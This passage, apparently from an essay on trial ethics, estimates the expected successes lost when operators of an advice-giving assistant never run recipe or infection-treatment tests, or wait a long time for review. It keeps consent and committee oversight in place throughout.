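In both cases, operators who are too cautious ever to run the test give up those 60,000 expected successes. For recipes, this means many slightly worse dinners, spread across so many people that few would notice. For infections, it means a 30% chance that 200,000 people per million who could have been cured remain ill.

Delay can do similar harm. Suppose the service has a million users a year and review takes 286 days, the median in the study of veterans' clinics by Green and colleagues. About 784,000 people would receive advice before the test began, with an expected loss of 47,000 successes. A 30-day review would reduce that loss to about 5,000. The recipe test can avoid the delay by relying on a general protocol, but the infection test needs its own review, so its operators should pay for enough qualified reviewers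 to examine it carefully and quickly.

None of these figures would justify skipping consent. If the trial reached its cap without a clear answer, the assistant would go back to recommending the known treatment, and the committee would decide whether the evidence so far justified asking more patients to take part.
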